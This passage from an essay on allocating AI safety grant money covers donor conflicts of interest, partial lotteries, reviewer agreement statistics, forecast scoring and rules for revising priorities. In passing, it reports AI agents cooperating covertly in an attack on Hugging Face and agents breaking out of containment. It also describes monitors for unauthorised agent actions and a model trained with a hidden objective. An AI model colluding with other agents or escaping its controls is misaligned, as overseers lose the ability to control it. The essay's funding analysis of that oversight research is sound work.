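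Experienced researchers can be scarce even when money isn't. In the comments on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a commenter called Buck said that research into models' internal mechanisms had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because of what the people who did it could have worked on instead. If Buck is right, a grant that attracts ten good researchers to a popular area deprives the field of other work worth much more than their salaries. But a funder who avoids large bets for this reason could worsen the problem Braun himself raised, which is that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research.

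A foundation can only partly relieve a shortage of computing power. It can pay for a university team's experiments, but it can't decide how a developer divides its own machines. In Gan's model, a developer that shifts computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Also taking computing power from capability research lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point, even under the best rule tested.

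Access to models and records can matter more than any of these. The foundation should ask for a written promise of access before it scores any proposal that depends on a developer's private records. If it can't get one, it should give more weight to research on open-weight models.

### Money that depends on AI companies

Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes funders of research on AI's dangers who also profit from AI. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that these pledges would total $37.8 billion if the company went public at a valuation of $380 billion. Commentators with no connection to this money are hard to find. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient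 Giving.

Donors who own shares in an AI developer could bias the field without anyone falsifying a result. They may sincerely prefer research that makes the developer's products safer to sell over research that could delay a release or support a ban. If most large donors have this preference, the second kind of research will get little money.

Developers also support research with their own products. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models. The credits are useful for that work, but they don't pay an auditor's salary or fund a study that needs a different tool.

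Donors have responded to the worry about conflicts of interest in several ways. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main backers, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes India's *Change agents* valued the stake at about $500 million, and Tuna said they wanted to direct any large return to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple no longer stand to gain personally, but the charities they support could still receive more if Anthropic's shares rise.

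Another reply is that someone has to fund outside scrutiny. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that such scrutiny increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

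Grantmakers were discussing this dependence in November. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another thought safety funding might be much less useful after a crash anyway. This could be true of work on superintelligence, because superintelligence would probably be further away. But people would still use existing models for fraud, and research on that could lose its funding too.

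A foundation with no shares in AI companies can do some good by looking for questions that shareholders have reason to avoid. The rule of equal marginal returns supports this, because the best of those questions are more likely to be unfunded. The foundation should also insist that grantees can publish without a developer's approval, except for details that would help attackers.

### Drawing lots

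The foundation may still have money for one more grant and several proposals it can't rank against each other. It could then use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest.

Suppose two proposals remain, one worth 10 units and the other 8, and the panel doesn't know which is which. If it picks the better one 55% of the time, it gets 9.1 units on average, compared with 9 from a coin toss. The extra 0.1 units may not be worth another day of the panel's time. Experts did no better than a coin toss in Wen and colleagues' test of research ideas, but reviewers may be better at judging whether a team can finish its project. If they are right 75% of the time, their choice is worth 9.5 units on average, and the extra 0.5 units could easily justify another meeting.

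Lotteries make the most sense where scores are nearly tied, as many were in the childhood pneumonia exercise. They also leave less room for favouritism in the last few decisions. But a simple draw can undo the foundation's efforts to diversify. If it has two grants left to award and four of the six remaining proposals are for reasoning monitors, there is a 40% chance that both grants will go to monitors. The foundation can avoid this by drawing one proposal from the monitors and one from the rest.

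## Checking and revising the priorities

Once the foundation has made its grants, it may wait years to see whether they reduced harm, and for the worst harms it may never find out. Meanwhile, it can ask four questions about its list:

- Would another panel have produced the same list?
- Do the same options stay at the top under other weights?
- Did anyone act on the list?
- Did the results that the foundation predicted arrive?

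A list can do well on all four and still be wrong, because a second panel may share the first one's mistakes. Bad answers are more informative. If two panels choose completely different projects, for example, the foundation knows it can't rely on either ranking.

### Agreement between panels

Grant agencies have the most data on whether panels agree. They usually measure *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. It is also the correlation we should expect between two reviewers, or two panels, who score the same proposals separately. If one reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n reviewers:

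reliability of the average = n × r ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With r = 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43, and sixteen reach 3.2 ÷ 4, or 0.8. Suppose the foundation funds the top 30% of proposals and the scores follow a bell curve. Two panels of three would then share only about half of their picks, and two panels of sixteen would share about 70%, compared with 30% by chance.

Estimates of r differ a lot. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists score 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimated that three reviewers together reach a reliability of only 0.2, and that it takes twelve to reach 0.5. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018)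 found no agreement among reviewers of 25 proposals, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that NIH had funded all 25 of those proposals. If the proposals are all good, they differ little in quality, and reliability has to be low. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. When they kept only the best two-thirds of the applications, the estimate fell to zero. (They picked the best ones using the same scores whose agreement they were measuring, which exaggerates the fall.)

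Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and got results in between. In the table, the one-reviewer figure for Forscher and colleagues and the three-reviewer figures for Hesselberg and colleagues come from the formula.

| Study | Proposals | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all funded | 0 | 0 |
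| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all funded eventually | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690, at four funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076, of every quality | 0.34 | 0.61 |

So reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones, but they are much worse at ranking the strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* also found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. The foundation's difficult choices are among strong proposals, so it should probably expect a reliability near the top of the table.

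Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* found that experts' scores for European research fellowships and networks were generally very close, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But close scores don't mean a panel can rank proposals. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers and the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores.

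Discussion can also create a misleading impression of agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so reviewers had converged with their own panel but not with other panels.

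The foundation could try to train its reviewers to score more consistently, but Hesselberg and colleagues give little reason to expect this to help much. Differences in reviewers' general harshness or leniency explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting for them would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Reviewers with special responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less, while outside subject experts disagreed about 15% more. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and extra reviewers to help more, though they warn that any gains may be small.

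The foundation can test its own panel by splitting the reviewers at random into two halves before any discussion and correlating the halves' average scores. If the correlation is 0.5, the formula with n = 2 gives a reliability of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, for the whole panel. Errors that both halves share count as agreement and raise this figure.

### Review scores and later output

Agreement would matter less if the scores predicted good research. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that better scores went with more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of those grants with scores in the top fifth, because grants with worse scores would rarely be funded today.

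Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If NIH had used the scores to choose half of these grants, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

These results are compatible, since reviewers again seem able to tell weak applications from strong ones but not strong ones from very strong ones. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they don't show how the rejected applications would have turned out. If citations are a poor measure of good research, a low correlation with them is only weak evidence against the reviewers.

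### The effect of other weights

The foundation can redo its ranking with equal weights in an afternoon, as anyone can with the childhood pneumonia list. It can also publish the weight at which each close decision would change. Suppose option A scores 80 for importance and 50 for tractability, and option B scores 65 and 70. A ranks higher only if importance gets more than 57% of the weight. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it should be above 57%.

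Rudan and Sheikh go further and propose testing whole priority-setting methods against one another on the same decision. Researchers would compare how sensitive each method's ranking is to the weights, how consistent the ranking is when they repeat the exercise, how long the method takes, and how good the funded research turns out to be. The proposal has no results yet.

### What happened after a list appeared

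In 2015 a network of children's emergency specialists in the UK and Ireland published its first list of research priorities. According to the 2026 update, *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies at multiple hospitals have since addressed most of them and helped to change national guidelines. The network says the list underpinned its research for a decade, but its own members proposed the questions and might have studied many of them without a list.

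Sometimes we can trace a single priority to a funder. In 2010, a British partnership on vitiligo, a skin condition, asked how well light therapy works when combined with creams. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research later paid for a trial of 517 people, which tested steroid ointment and light therapy separately and together. The funder might have supported the trial even without the partnership's question, because doctors already used both treatments.

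Follow-up studies also rely heavily on people who made the lists. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people, 13 of whom had led a partnership and one of whom was a funder. Rudan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the CHNRI method had not yet been shown to affect funders. They suggested interviewing policymakers at the main funding bodies and comparing how much research each topic received before and after a list appeared.

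A before-and-after comparison would be misleading in AI safety because the field has grown so fast that almost any topic on a list from 2022 would show a large increase. It would be better to compare questions just above the cut-off with those just below it. Experts gave these nearly the same scores, but only the ones above the cut-off appeared on the published list. Suppose that within five years funders supported six of the top ten questions and five of the next ten. The estimated effect of the list would be about one additional question funded, which could be due to chance with numbers this small.

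Before it publishes its list, the foundation can also ask other funders what they plan to support, then ask them again a year later. If a funder has changed its plans, staff can ask why. Comparing the two Singapore editions can't replace this because it shows what the writers changed, not what funders did.

### Predicting the results of a project

Before a project starts, the foundation should write down what result it expects, by when, and which decision the result should change. For a new monitor, the record might read:

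- Result: the monitor catches at least 90% of unauthorised actions in transcripts that another team prepared, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 actions (probability 40%).
- Date: 30 June 2027.
- Decision: if the monitor fails this test, the foundation doesn't pay for the second year.

Staff should store the record somewhere they can't edit it, such as a public registry. Someone outside the project should estimate the probability of meeting the target, since the team has reason to set an easy target and call it difficult.

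Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the result arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose staff gave ten projects a 70% chance each, and four succeeded. Each success scores 0.09 and each failure 0.49, for an average of 0.33. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the 70% figure were right and the projects were independent, four or fewer would succeed only about 5% of the time. Staff should therefore lower their estimates for the next round, unless the failures had a common cause.

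The foundation can also follow up on proposals it rejected. If half of those applicants found money elsewhere and produced the same result, the foundation's grants probably add less than it assumed.

The best evidence on how well people can make such predictions comes from replications, in which a new team repeats a published study. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers had traded bets on whether findings in psychology and other social sciences would replicate. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings. Surveys of the participants did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.56 between answers and outcomes, compared with 0.58 for market prices. A foundation with a small panel can therefore probably use a survey instead of a market.

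AI systems do some of this work well. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. The correlation was no lower for studies that had not been published when the model's training data ended, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

Predicting the results of replications and survey experiments is easier than the foundation's task, though, because a replication tests a finding someone has already claimed, and survey experiments resemble thousands of earlier ones. The experts in Wen and colleagues' test did no better than chance on untried research ideas. Registered predictions may therefore be more useful for finding out how little staff know than for choosing projects.

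### Proxy outcomes in AI safety

A project can produce its predicted result even if that result has nothing to do with harm. The proxies that funders use after a project ends, before any effect on the world, can also be unrelated to harm.

Citations are the easiest to count, but they measure attention. Fang and colleagues also note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, so newer grants can look better than older ones of equal quality. In AI safety, a paper on a new jailbreak may get citations from people who build better attacks, while a containment study that leads one developer to change its systems may get hardly any.

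Benchmark gains can come from flaws in the benchmark. TruthfulQA, from 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and safety researchers used it widely. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without using the questions, because the wrong answers could be recognized from the answer choices alone. The benchmark's creators then released a new version and recommended it over the old one. Grant-funded work that raised a model's score on the old version might only have trained the model to spot the odd answer out.

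Even a sound benchmark may measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on several safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlate strongly with models' general ability. Developers would have made most of those gains without safety research. The foundation should compare the new model with others of similar ability before crediting a project with progress.

Adoption by developers is more closely tied to reducing harm. But a developer may adopt a monitor because it is cheap, run it on customers' agents and not on its own internal ones, or ignore its alarms. The developer might also have built something similar anyway. The foundation should get a written answer from the developer on how many alarms someone investigated and what changed as a result.

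The number of failures found in real models is hard to interpret because it also depends on how thoroughly the team searched. If a team finds ten failures one year and thirty the next, the models may have become worse, or the team may have searched three times as long. If it finds none, the model may be safe, or the search may have been poor.

One remedy is to plant known faults. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, they are catching about three-quarters, which suggests about 40 real faults in total. This assumes that the real faults are no harder to find than the planted ones, which is doubtful for a model that hides its behaviour. In a similar test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its internals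 or training data.

### When to change the list

The foundation should write its rules for revising the list when it makes the grants, before anyone knows whom the rules will favour. A workable set might be:

1. For every grant, staff name the events that would undermine it or make another option much better. Examples are a developer withdrawing access, another funder committing $5 million to the same problem, or an agent causing damage outside a test. Such an event triggers a two-week review of the grants it affects, and only those.
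2. Every six months, staff review the whole list on a fixed date. Gradual changes may never trigger a review, and a quiet half-year is evidence too.
3. Each project has a milestone and a stopping rule.
4. About $3 million of the $10 million goes to long projects, which the foundation stops only if a core assumption fails, the team falls apart or someone has committed misconduct.

At the six-monthly review, staff should rescore an option only when they can name a new fact that bears on it. If a new panel rescored everything, the rankings would change even when nothing about the proposals had. With a reliability of 0.43, a proposal that the old panel scored one standard deviation above the mean would, on average, score only 0.43 standard deviations above the mean with the new panel.

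A stopping rule has to allow for good projects that miss early milestones. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success. Projects that will succeed miss their first milestone 20% of the time, and projects that will fail miss it 70% of the time. After a miss, the chance of success drops to 16%, and after a hit it rises to 64%. If success is worth 4 units and finishing costs another $1 million, the expected value of continuing is 0.64 units after a miss and 2.56 after a hit. A foundation that can get 1 unit by spending $1 million elsewhere should therefore stop after a miss, regardless of how much it has already spent. It will sometimes stop a project that would have succeeded.

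Protecting long projects also has a drawback, because the foundation will keep funding some that it would drop if it compared them with every new proposal. In return, researchers can plan four years of work without defending it whenever forecasts of AI progress change. A cap on the protected share limits the loss if the deadline turns out to be close.

Suppose the foundation had adopted these rules in January 2026. It had funded a monitor that reads each agent's actions separately, a containment test, and a four-year theory project, and it still had $2 million to spend. The July attack on Hugging Face would have triggered a review because agents had caused damage outside a test.

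The monitor would have looked weaker, because the agents had cooperated covertly and a monitor that reads one agent at a time could miss a plan spread across several. Staff would have asked the team to add a test with groups of agents, and recorded a new prediction for it. Further containment work would have looked more valuable, but also more likely to attract the developers' own money. So staff would have asked the developers' safety teams about their plans before committing any of the $2 million. The theory project would have continued unless the attack contradicted one of its core assumptions.

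By August, people knew that Anthropic's agents had broken out too. That would have given staff a reason to spend the $2 million on tests covering several developers' set-ups, and to insist on access to more than one company before paying.
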